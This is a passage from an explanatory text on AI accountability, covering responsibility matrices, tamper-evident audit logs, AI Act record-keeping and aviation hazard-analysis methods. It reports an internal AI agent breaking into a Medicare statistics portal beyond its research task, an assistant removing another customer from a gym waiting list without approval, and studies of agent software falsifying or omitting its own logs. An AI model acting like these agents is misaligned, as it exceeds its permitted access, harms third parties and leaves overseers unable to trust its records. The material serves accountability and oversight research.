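The Australian interviews involved more senior people. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 21 CSIRO interviews that Lu and colleagues used. Twelve of the interviewees led teams or groups. The interviewees had volunteered or been recommended by earlier participants, and each received a summary of Australia's AI ethics principles beforehand. Three interviewers asked participants which three or four principles mattered most in their work, then how they had dealt with those principles.

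Accountability came up in 13 of the 21 interviews, compared with 19 for reliability and safety and 8 for contestability. These counts measure what people discussed after reading a list, so they are weak evidence of what developers think about unprompted. One participant pointed out that tracing who was accountable for a failure might require sensitive information that the organisations involved would not share. The interviewee who said they had no control over a system ten years later may well have been right, but developers then need to know who takes over the decisions.

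### How a responsibility matrix works

A responsibility matrix is a table with one row for each decision in a system's lifecycle. Project managers often use a version called RACI, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. In RACI, the accountable person is the one who signs off the work. That person is accountable in Bovens's sense only if someone can question them, so a matrix for accountability also needs a column for whoever can do so, which Bovens calls the forum.

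Each row should have a single approver, because two approvers may each assume that the other has checked. The approver needs the power to say no, even when that delays a launch, and should not be the person who did the work. Banks take this further by separating the people who build models from those who review them. Anyone who must be consulted should see the evidence before the decision is made.

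Suppose the benefits agency buys a tool that summarises medical files for its case owners. A software company makes the tool using a language model it rents from an AI company. They fill in three of the rows as follows.

| Decision | Does the work | Can approve or stop it | Must be consulted | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release the tool** | Software company's test engineers | Software company's head of product | Agency's senior case owners | The agency, under its contract |
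| **Update the model** | AI company's engineers | AI company's release manager | AI company's safety staff | AI company's board |
| **Suspend the tool after errors** | Software company's support team | Software company's head of operations | Agency's claims manager | The agency, under its contract |

In March the AI company updates the model. The new version scores better on the company's general tests but tends to skip the last pages of very long documents, where hospitals put specialists' reports. The agency wrongly refuses 140 people before a case owner notices the problem in May.

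Every cell in the table is filled in, but nobody decided that the new version of the model was good enough for disability claims. The head of product approved the tool when it used the old version, which worked. The release manager approved an update that passed all of the AI company's tests, but none of those tests involved medical files. The head of operations could have suspended the tool, but nobody told her that the model had changed.

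The table needs another row for accepting a new model version in this tool. The software company's engineers would rerun their tests on long medical files, the head of product would approve or reject the update and answer to the agency, and the release manager would have to explain what had changed. This works only if the AI company keeps the old version running in the meantime, which the software company has to secure by contract.

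A small customer may not get that term. The head of product would then be signing for updates she cannot refuse, which would put her in a moral crumple zone too. It would be more honest to list the AI company's release manager as the only person who can stop an update, so that the agency can see the risk before it buys. The refused claimants are also missing from the last column. Neither company has to answer to them under this table, so the agency must do so for the whole chain.

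### The agent in the Medicare portal

Responsibility is harder to assign for AI agents, because they can take actions that nobody thought to list. In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

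OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

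The harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data consisted of aggregated statistics and that nobody's individual medical data had been accessed. The agent's actions caused the breach, and nothing in the timeline suggests that anyone at OpenAI told it to break in. But people had set the task, connected the agent to the internet and run it without the usual safeguards. The weakness in the portal also contributed.

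Both organisations could therefore have prevented the breach. Services Australia could have found and fixed the weakness, and OpenAI could have restricted the agent's access or monitored it as it worked. OpenAI had logged enough of the agent's actions to reconstruct the breach later, but took almost two months to do so. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen this behaviour is less clear. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* describes such incidents as "warnings months ago". This is evidence against a responsibility gap, although the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight.

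It is much easier to say who had to account for the incident. OpenAI had built the agent and was running it for its own purposes, so it was both provider and deployer and had no customer to blame. Whoever was at fault, it owed Services Australia a prompt warning, because the agency could not fix a weakness it did not know about. At least 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and then send a detailed account, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August and still sent a full report in September.

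The government also had trouble with roles. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia has a named accountable official for AI, but that role covers the agency's own use of AI, and this agent came from outside. PM&C found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method, and that the government's procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not suit this kind of incident.

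Several forums then demanded an account. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The government had to answer too, and released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them.

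Responsibility is harder to divide when an agent acts for a separate user. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cyber security agency, discussed an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a booking but approved neither step. The assistant's provider could have made it ask before changing someone else's place, and the gym's software could have blocked the change. The customer who lost the place will probably complain about the user, who had the least control over how the assistant acted.

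Consequences for OpenAI are less certain. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to report cyber incidents rapidly. The prime minister gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

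The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that behaves harmfully and do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. As described, the offence would avoid the problem of intent, because the case would depend on the company's precautions. To defend itself, a company would need to show who gave the agent its access, what they checked and who could have stopped it.

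## Keeping records that let others trace a decision

A company can show who gave an agent its access, and what they checked, only if somebody recorded it at the time. The same is true of ordinary decisions. Suppose one of the 140 people whom the benefits agency wrongly refused appeals in September. The tool summarised her medical file in April and left out a specialist's report on the last pages. An appeals officer now has to work out what happened, although the companies have since changed the tool.

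The officer needs the medical file as it stood that day and the summary that the case owner saw. He needs the exact version of the language model, the data that the software company used to adapt it, and the configuration, including the standing instructions to the model, its output settings and any connected documents or filters. He also needs to know who approved the refusal, when, and whether that person had corrected the summary. Finally, he needs a list of later changes, because without one he might test the repaired tool, get an accurate summary and conclude that the claimant is wrong.

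Running the tool again is a poor substitute for a saved output, because language models usually choose words partly at random and can summarize the same file differently each time. The model may also have changed while its name stayed the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models online. One of them, DeepSeek, has replaced the model behind the name deepseek-chat several times since May 2024. All nine offer dated or numbered version names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents. The software company should log a dated version name, but it has to trust the AI company that the name still refers to the same model.

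### What each kind of record is good for

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which describe the data's origin, contents, intended use and limits. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, which give similar information about a trained model, including its test results. A traceability matrix is a table that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Makers of medical devices keep a larger collection of such documents, called the design history file. An event log is a dated list of what people and programs did.

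| Record | What a reader can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Datasheet** | Where the data came from and whom it covers | How a model trained on it behaves |
| **Model card** | What the model is for, how it scored and where it is weak | What it did in a particular case |
| **Traceability matrix** | Which code and test belong to each requirement | Whether the requirement and the test were any good |
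| **Event log** | What happened, in what order and under whose name | Why it happened |

The appeals officer would need to combine several of these records. The matrix might link the requirement that summaries cover the whole file to a test on long medical files, which the software company last ran in January. The event log would show that the AI company updated the model in March. Together, they show that nobody had tested the new version on long files.

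### How complete model documentation is

Most studies of model documentation use Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed the site's 500 most-downloaded models. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had safety-specific content, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Because the analysis relied on keywords, it probably overstates the amount of useful safety information. Many safety sections only warn that a model may produce harmful content, without describing any test or observed failure. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance documentation a model had, so users apparently do not reward developers for writing it.

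Developers describe a model more often than they say where it should not be used. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 model cards and found the architecture and evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%, and anything on interpretability in about 20%. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18 popular cards had content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

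Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied far more models in less depth. They used a program to turn the pages of 97,940 models into standard machine-readable inventories. Every inventory had the required fields, which cover little more than the format and the model's identity. Information on limitations and safety risks was sparse or missing, perhaps partly because the program could overlook limitations that developers described in ordinary prose.

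These studies measured whether information was present, not whether it was correct. They also mostly concern models that anyone can download. Companies that sell access to their models document more, and seven of the nine that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish numerical safety results. The problem for their customers is linking those results to the model they are using.

### How a hash chain exposes later changes

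An organisation that fears blame has a reason to edit its event log. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character produces a very different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

Each entry in the log gets a hash computed from its own text and the hash of the entry before it. If eₙ is the text of entry n and H is the hash function, then

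hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀. Suppose entry 3 records that the case owner refused a claim at 10:06, four minutes after the summary appeared, and entry 4 records that the agency sent the letter. A manager later changes 10:06 to 10:36 so that the case owner seems to have read the file properly. Anyone who recomputes h₃ now gets a different value from the stored one. If the manager also replaces the stored h₃, h₄ no longer matches, because the software computed it from the old h₃.

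The manager can make the altered chain pass the check by recomputing every hash from entry 3 onwards. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, therefore has operators store the latest hash outside the log, in a place where nobody can overwrite it. If the agency sends that hash to an outside body every night, the manager can still rewrite the log but cannot make it match the hash that body holds.

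A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was written, because the hash function works the same way on false entries as on true ones. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, a program that runs an AI coding agent and records what it does. They added a hash chain and made the program falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

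Missing entries cause a similar problem. An agent that sends two approved emails and logs both leaves the same log as one that also sends a third, unapproved email without logging it. The log alone therefore cannot establish that a person approved every email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this formally. One unapproved email is enough to disprove the claim, but to support it an auditor needs a record that would reveal every email, such as the log of a mail server that all outgoing messages must pass through.

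### An audit trail for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes a way to combine technical logs with records of human decisions. Engineering teams often already log training runs and software changes, but the reasons for approving them may be in emails or somebody's memory.

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small additions to existing software record events such as a training run, a test result or a change to the model's instructions. People record approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal safeguard) and attestations (signed statements, for example that the team had the right to use some data), each with a named owner, a reason and a scope. The storage layer puts all the events into one hash-chained log. In the use layer, an auditor can check the chain, find everything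 about one model or release, and compare two versions.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators would look up which model and instructions were in use that day, which customers had access and who had approved the release. An organisation could also adopt stricter rules, such as requiring a logged approval before each release. Companies that won't share their full logs can give each other signed references to particular entries. The AI company could have used one to tell the software company about the March update without revealing how it trained the model.

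They built a small working version, which suggests that the logging is easy to add, but they did not test whether auditors find it useful or whether organisations fill it in honestly. They also overstate one benefit by claiming that recomputing the chain would reveal missing entries at the end. If someone deletes the last ten entries, the remaining chain is still valid, so detecting the deletion requires an outside copy of the latest hash.

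Even a perfect trail would show the order of events but not their causes. The benefits agency might see that wrongful refusals rose after the model changed, but it would still have to compare summaries with medical files to find out why.

### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. This duty applies from the same postponed dates as the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

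The law specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For a benefits system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, BAUER GROUP's compliance handbook. A claimant who was too ill to appeal for seven months might find that the agency had already deleted the logs.

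Standards could again supply the missing detail. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international logging standard was in final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. Zhao's main objection is that the Article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as "a person approves every refusal". *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* adds that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss much of what goes wrong between people and AI, such as confusion over who was supposed to check the result. The appeals officer could therefore have logs of thousands of technical events and still be unable to tell whether anyone had read the file.

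### When a traceable decision is still unjustified

With excellent records, an auditor could trace the benefits agency's tool to its approval and its tests. But the approval and tests covered only the old model, so they didn't justify using the new one.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, August 2026), a paper on software that AI agents help to build, distinguishes traceability from justifiability. Traceability concerns how things relate to one another, while justifiability concerns whether the evidence available at the time justified a step, such as releasing a new version. A check for justifiability can therefore end with a refusal to release.

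Azarang sets four conditions for a release. The team must release exactly the software it evaluated. The whole configuration, including the model version, instructions and tools, must match the one it evaluated. The evidence must come from that configuration, not an earlier one. Someone with the authority to approve that configuration must have done so, in the right order relative to the evidence. The software company had not changed its own code in March, so the update would meet the first condition. It would fail the other three because the configuration was new, and the evidence and approval were for the old one.

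These conditions are useful because a computer can check them, but that also means a release can count as "justified" even if the test was far too easy or the approver had not read the results. Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

Azarang examined whether existing records would let anyone tell if a release was justified, but did not measure how many real releases were. The larger study covered the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for releasing conventional software and 27 for running AI models and agents. It found none that recorded a hash of the full configuration by default. Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms recorded a version number for all or most of the configuration, but what a version number refers to can change. Thirteen of the 20 conventional platforms recorded by default who approved a release and when, compared with 8 of the 27 AI platforms.

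The other study examined 30 public software projects. Azarang chose 15 of them because they had adopted tools for publishing signed statements that tie a release to the way it was built. Five of these had published evidence that an outsider could check from end to end, and two did not meet that standard. Azarang could not assess the other eight, mostly because their GitHub releases contained only source code and the finished software was on another site.

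Azarang worked alone and had AI models grade everything twice, the second time without access to the first results. The two rounds agreed on the published evidence for only 19 of the 30 projects, so the exact counts are uncertain, although both rounds identified the same five successes. The finding that no platform records a full configuration hash is firmer, because the second round also found none. But it is based on the platforms' documentation, which may not match what they do.

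Software can apply such checks quickly. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, built a system that stops counting old test evidence when a team switches to a different model and returns a verdict of "inconclusive" until new evidence arrives. Recalculating a verdict after a policy change took about a millisecond, so the slow part is running the new tests.

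### Records that AI agents write about their own work

AI agents can also write the records. In *Agile V*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) had separate agents write the requirements, code, tests and compliance documents for a small project. A person approved the requirements before the agents built anything, and approved the result before release. The agent that wrote the tests saw the requirements but not the code, so that its tests would check whether the software did what it was supposed to do.

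The project was a test system for electronic devices, with 8 requirements, 54 automated tests and about 500 lines of code. Over two rounds of work, the agents produced a requirements specification, a traceability matrix, test logs, a record of the reasons for decisions, a risk register and a validation summary. The person in charge gave six prompts per round. In the second round, a checking agent found ten defects, six of them major. The agents corrected the major ones, and the software then passed all 54 tests.

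This shows that agents can produce a full set of documents with little human effort, and that separating the builder from the tester can catch real mistakes. It is weak evidence about anything larger. Koch and Wellbrock estimate that a conventional team would have needed about a week to write the code. They evaluated their own method, and no outside auditor examined the documents. The software had passed every test in the first round too, but those tests were narrower and did not check for invalid input.

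The code and the tests also came from the same AI-written requirements. If an agent misunderstood what the customer wanted, the code and tests could share the error, and the matrix would still link every requirement to a passed test. The recorded reasons deserve even more caution, because an agent can write a plausible reason for any decision, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether that reason influenced the decision.

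Dai and colleagues show why someone else should check the records an agent's software keeps. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left some of the model's actions out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had tampered with it. Careful readers also miss many altered records. When the researchers altered records in one place, the best AI reader flagged 49% of them, along with 5% of the unaltered ones. The majority verdict of human readers was worse, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

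Keeping a second log outside the agent's software worked much better. The researchers used it to record what passed between that software and the model, then compared the two logs. In one set of tests, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were short coding tasks in a controlled setting, and the researchers had no reason to falsify their log. A company that controls both logs could falsify both, so a different team or organisation should keep the second one.

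Approvals should likewise be recorded by a system separate from the AI tool. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent's own log shows that a user clicked "confirm" before the agent emailed a document to the press. The company's authorisation server is supposed to record every approval, along with the recipient and the document, but it has no matching entry, so the email broke company policy, whatever the user meant by the click. At the benefits agency, the case management system, not the tool that wrote the summary, should record who approved a refusal. Even then, the record would not show that the case owner had understood the file.

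### What the records cost

EU data protection law still applies to the health information in the benefits agency's logs. Ojewale and colleagues advise keeping entries short, restricting access, logging hashes instead of text where possible, and recording who looks at the logs. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that encrypts personal content and lets an organisation erase it later without breaking the hash chain, because the chain covers only a hash of the content. After erasing the content, the agency can still prove that it made a decision but can no longer check whether the decision was right.

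A hash does not always hide the data it was made from. If an entry contains only a diagnosis code, an employee can hash every possible code and see which one matches, unless the software adds a secret random value before hashing. Staff also lose some privacy, because the timestamps that show a case owner had four minutes per file would also let a manager rank employees by speed.

An AI company can protect its trade secrets more easily when customers only need to know whether a model has changed. It can publish a hash of each version, and customers can compare hashes without seeing the model. Finding out why the new version skips the last pages would require much more access, which the company might grant to an auditor bound by confidentiality but not to every customer.

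Staff time is harder to assess because hardly anyone has measured it. Koch and Wellbrock estimate that compliance documents would take 24 of the 104 hours a conventional team would need for their project, but that figure comes from a cost model. Using agents saves writing time, but checking the documents properly uses up some of the time saved.

If the benefits agency's staff spent five extra minutes documenting each of its 40,000 refusals a year, the work would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time employees. Software can log the model version and the length of each file with almost no extra work per case, so staff should use the five minutes to record the reason for the refusal, which software cannot supply reliably. Without the automatic logs, the agency would not know which refusals the March update affected and would have to recheck every refusal from March to May. That is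 about 6,700 cases, and at an hour each, rechecking them would take twice as long as a year of documentation.

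## Hazard analysis, assurance levels and incident reports from aviation

Good records would help the benefits agency find out why its tool skipped the specialists' reports, but only after it had refused 140 people who should have been paid. Aircraft makers look for possible failures before they can cause a crash, and develop the parts whose failure would be most dangerous under the strictest rules. Once an aircraft is flying, pilots and mechanics report close calls so that others can avoid them.

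Suppose an airport installs cameras along its runway and trains a model to spot debris, such as bolts, stones and strips of tyre. When the model finds something, it alerts the control tower, where a controller can hold take-offs and send a driver to look. Even small debris can cause a fatal accident. In July 2000, a Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a metal strip that had fallen from another aircraft. A tyre burst, the Concorde caught fire, and 113 people died.

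### Scoring failures one at a time

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's functions and work out how each could fail. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) says FMEA has been used on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. Raji and colleagues include it in their proposed audit of AI systems.

For each failure, the team writes down the effect, the cause and the existing ways to detect it. It then scores, from 1 to 10, how severe the effect is, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect. A 10 for detectability has to mean "hardest to detect", because otherwise the failures that staff catch most easily would be rated the most dangerous. The team multiplies the three scores and starts work on the failures with the highest products. For the debris detector, part of the analysis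 might look like this.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera image freezes** | Tower sees a clear runway for hours | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| **Wrong position given** | Driver searches the wrong stretch | 6 | 3 | 4 | 72 |
| **Metal strip missed** | Aircraft hits it during take-off | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| **Shadow mistaken for debris** | Take-offs stop for a few minutes | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |

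The frozen image rightly ranks first, because the screen looks the same as it does on a quiet day. Adding an alarm that sounds when the image stops changing might lower the detectability score from 8 to 2 and the product from 144 to 36.

The last two rows show the problem with ranking failures by the product of their scores. A missed strip (10 × 2 × 3) and a false alarm (3 × 4 × 5) both come to 60, although a missed strip could kill everyone on board an aircraft and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. A team that followed the numbers would treat the two as equally urgent and would correct the wrong positions before either.

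Multiplying the scores has no sound basis, because they are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products, so very different failures often tie. In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaced the product with a table in which severity counts first. The airport could require action on every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. The list of failures is more useful than the arithmetic, because someone had to identify the frozen image as a possible failure before it could be scored.

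### Looking for unsafe control

Accidents can also happen when every part works as intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is meant to find these cases. The team first decides which losses to prevent, such as deaths or a damaged aircraft. It then draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. At the airport, the tower controller instructs pilots and the driver, the detector sends alerts to the controller, and the driver reports what is on the runway.

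Next the team considers four ways each instruction could be unsafe. For the controller's instruction to stop take-offs, the results might include the following.

| The instruction is unsafe because it is | Example |
|---|---|
| **Missing** | The detector paused while the driver was on the runway and never restarted, so the controller sees no alert and lets an aircraft go |
| **Given when it causes harm** | After a false alarm, the controller tells a pilot to stop when the aircraft is going too fast to stop safely |
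| **Too late** | The detector checks several images before it sends an alert, and by then the aircraft is already moving |
| **Ended too soon** | The driver picks up one bolt and the controller restarts traffic, but there were two |

Finally, the team works out how each case could come about and what would prevent it. The late instruction is the most useful example because nothing has broken. The designers may have added the extra image checks to reduce false alarms, which would look like an improvement in the FMEA table. A team using FMEA could have listed "late alert" as a failure, but only if someone thought about how long a controller takes to clear an aircraft. STPA requires the team to consider that timing. The team might then require the detector to show unconfirmed sightings at once, labelled as such, and to display the time of its last complete scan.

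STPA has weaknesses too. It doesn't rank the dangerous scenarios it identifies, so a team with 80 of them needs another way to decide which to deal with first. It also depends on the diagram. If the team leaves out the contractor who cleans the cameras, it will probably miss the hazards the contractor creates. The aviation industry is still working out where to use the method. EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that a working group is preparing a report on using STPA for civil aircraft.

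### What AI practitioners thought of both methods

Rismani and colleagues asked people in the AI industry whether these methods could help them. Between June and August 2022, they interviewed 30 people from six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Only two were engineers, and the rest were researchers, advisers and managers. The participants first described how they handled such risks. They then heard an introduction of about five minutes to each method and spent ten minutes discussing how they would apply it to a system they had assessed before. The introductions used a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA.

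Participants were doing their work in many different ways, and they agreed strongly that both methods would give it useful structure. FMEA was more familiar to them, but they found it hard to divide a large model into separate functions. They also struggled to estimate likelihood. One researcher said of future harms, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely", which makes the occurrence score little more than a guess. Others asked whose losses the severity score should measure. In aviation everyone agrees on the worst outcome, but when a lending model wrongly refuses a loan, the bank loses a little interest while the applicant may lose a home.

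STPA appealed to participants because it starts from the people affected and what they could lose. But they thought it would need more training and more cooperation between teams, and they wanted evidence that it worked before trying it. They were unsure how either method could handle a model with no fixed use, such as a large language model. Several doubted that their companies would make the time, because product teams are rewarded for launching things. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

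These are first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering, and nobody in the study carried out an analysis. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners want more structure and that company incentives get in the way, but they cannot show whether FMEA or STPA would have found harms that existing reviews missed. Rismani and colleagues also mention an earlier eight-person study by Martelaro and colleagues, which concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

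AI agents have spread since 2022, and STPA may suit them better than it suits the models those participants had in mind. A team can consider how each action an agent could take, such as deleting a file or sending an email, might be unsafe, but it still has to know which actions are possible. The team cannot use either method to decide whether the system should exist at all. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. A hazard analysis could make such software only slightly safer and would not answer the objections to automating that judgement.

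### Stricter rules for more dangerous parts

In aviation, the severity of a failure also determines how strictly engineers must develop the part that could cause it. They give software a level from A (the highest) to E according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets more objectives for the higher levels. For large airliners, regulators also set a target for how rare each kind of failure should be.

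| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 71 |
| **B** | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 | 69 |
| **C** | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| **D** | Minor: a slight nuisance | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
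| **E** | None | No target | 0 |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but someone other than the developer must check 30 objectives at level A, compared with 18 at level B. Tests at level C must run every statement in the code, and tests at level A must also show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

The required assurance level depends on the aircraft as well as the failure. EUROCAE notes that a catastrophic failure requires level A on a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C on many small private ones. Some newer companies find the scheme too burdensome for drones and other lower-risk aircraft, and EUROCAE has a group working on a lighter standard for such aircraft.

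### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

It might seem simpler to test the software until everyone is confident that it meets the target. The rule of three, which the benefits agency's auditor used on 300 clean refusals, shows why this fails. If software fails at a constant rate, the rule works for hours as well as for cases. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need a failure-free run of about

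3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3,000,000,000 hours

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours without a failure. If the software failed once and the engineers corrected it, they would have a new program and would have to start again.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered the obvious workaround, in which several teams write the program separately and the system uses the majority output. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, two would fail together extremely rarely, but only if the failures were independent. Experiments had shown that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot assume independence, and measuring it would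 again take an impossible number of hours of testing.

Simulation makes test hours cheaper, but its results depend on whether the simulator includes the rare events that matter. If the simulator doesn't include low sun on a wet runway, testing in it cannot show how the debris detector behaves in those conditions.

Regulators therefore ask for a strict development process for software rather than a measured failure rate, and they take that process as a reason to trust the result. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours. The best support for it is the record of aircraft in service, where software that deviated from its requirements has very rarely caused a fatal airline crash, though wrong requirements have caused more trouble.

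### How learned models break the link to requirements

Much of that process consists of linking each requirement to its code and test in a traceability matrix. If a piece of code has no requirement behind it, developers must justify it or remove it, because it might do something nobody asked for.

A learned model has no such links. The airport can require the detector to find metal strips longer than three centimetres, but no line of code deals with metal strips. Training adjusts millions of numbers, and the ability to recognise a strip is spread across them. In a presentation on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their planned standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE describe the problem as a machine-made design that people cannot directly understand or trace to the system's purpose.

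The usual measures of code coverage are also of little use for testing neural networks. In ordinary software, a line of code that no test has run may contain a fault. In a typical neural network, a single picture can run almost every line, since the same calculations apply to every picture. A team could reach full coverage after one test and still know almost nothing about how the network performs on wet nights.

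### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed to replace the missing links with evidence about data and training. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency called this approach "learning assurance" and said the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will also perform well on data it has not seen.

EASA's March 2024 guidance sets out the work in detail. The airport's supplier would first define the conditions in which the detector must work, such as the range of light, rain and camera blur. It would turn these into requirements for the data, covering where the pictures came from, how accurate the labels are and whether the pictures represent all the conditions. It would need separate pictures for training the model, choosing between versions and running the final test. After training, it would estimate how much worse the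 model does on new pictures than on the ones it was trained on, and add a safety margin. It would then measure performance again once the model runs on the airport's equipment, because converting a model for new hardware can change its results.

After release, the supplier must still decide which data to record, watch for signs of worsening performance, and plan what the system should do in conditions it was not designed for. If fog hides the runway, the detector should report that its view is blocked instead of reporting no debris.

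All this makes the evidence much better than a single accuracy score, but EASA acknowledges in its guidance that the error estimates are averages. Suppose the detector misses 3% of debris overall. If 5% of debris falls on wet nights, the detector could be missing 20% of that debris and about 2% of the rest. EASA therefore asks developers to find the conditions where errors cluster and deal with them, for example by restricting the system's use.

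Averages also mislead when the airport relies on a backup. The driver also sees poorly on wet nights. Suppose the driver misses 10% of debris on inspections overall, but 40% on wet nights and about 8% otherwise. Then both miss almost 0.6% of debris, nearly twice the 0.3% obtained by multiplying the averages of 3% and 10%. Under the guidance, developers should check that the errors of supposedly independent parts are in fact uncorrelated. Correlated errors are the same problem Butler and Finelli described.

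In 2024 EASA said it would at first accept only machine learning parts that contain no aircraft items at level A or B. This is a cautious response to the weak evidence. Regulators would not have to believe that a learned model fails less than once in a billion hours, because they would not allow one in a job that requires such a low failure rate.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

Learning assurance needs a technical standard that developers can follow and inspectors can check against. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering body, have worked jointly on one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. The version they presented in August 2025 covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before release. It left out information security and human factors. For aircraft, it went no higher than level C, so a developer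 whose hazard assessment led to level A or B could not use it.

For ground equipment, the draft allowed software at the second-strictest level used for air traffic systems, which EASA's 2024 guidance excluded at first. A debris detector could therefore be acceptable under the draft but not under EASA's initial guidance, if regulators treated it as air traffic equipment.

The standard was still unpublished at the start of December 2026. After a first ballot brought in about 1,800 comments, the two bodies had aimed for June 2026, and EUROCAE's annual report then gave the third quarter. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, is due in June 2027. The first issue will therefore probably still cover only supervised learning, which would exclude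 large language models because developers train them partly by other methods.

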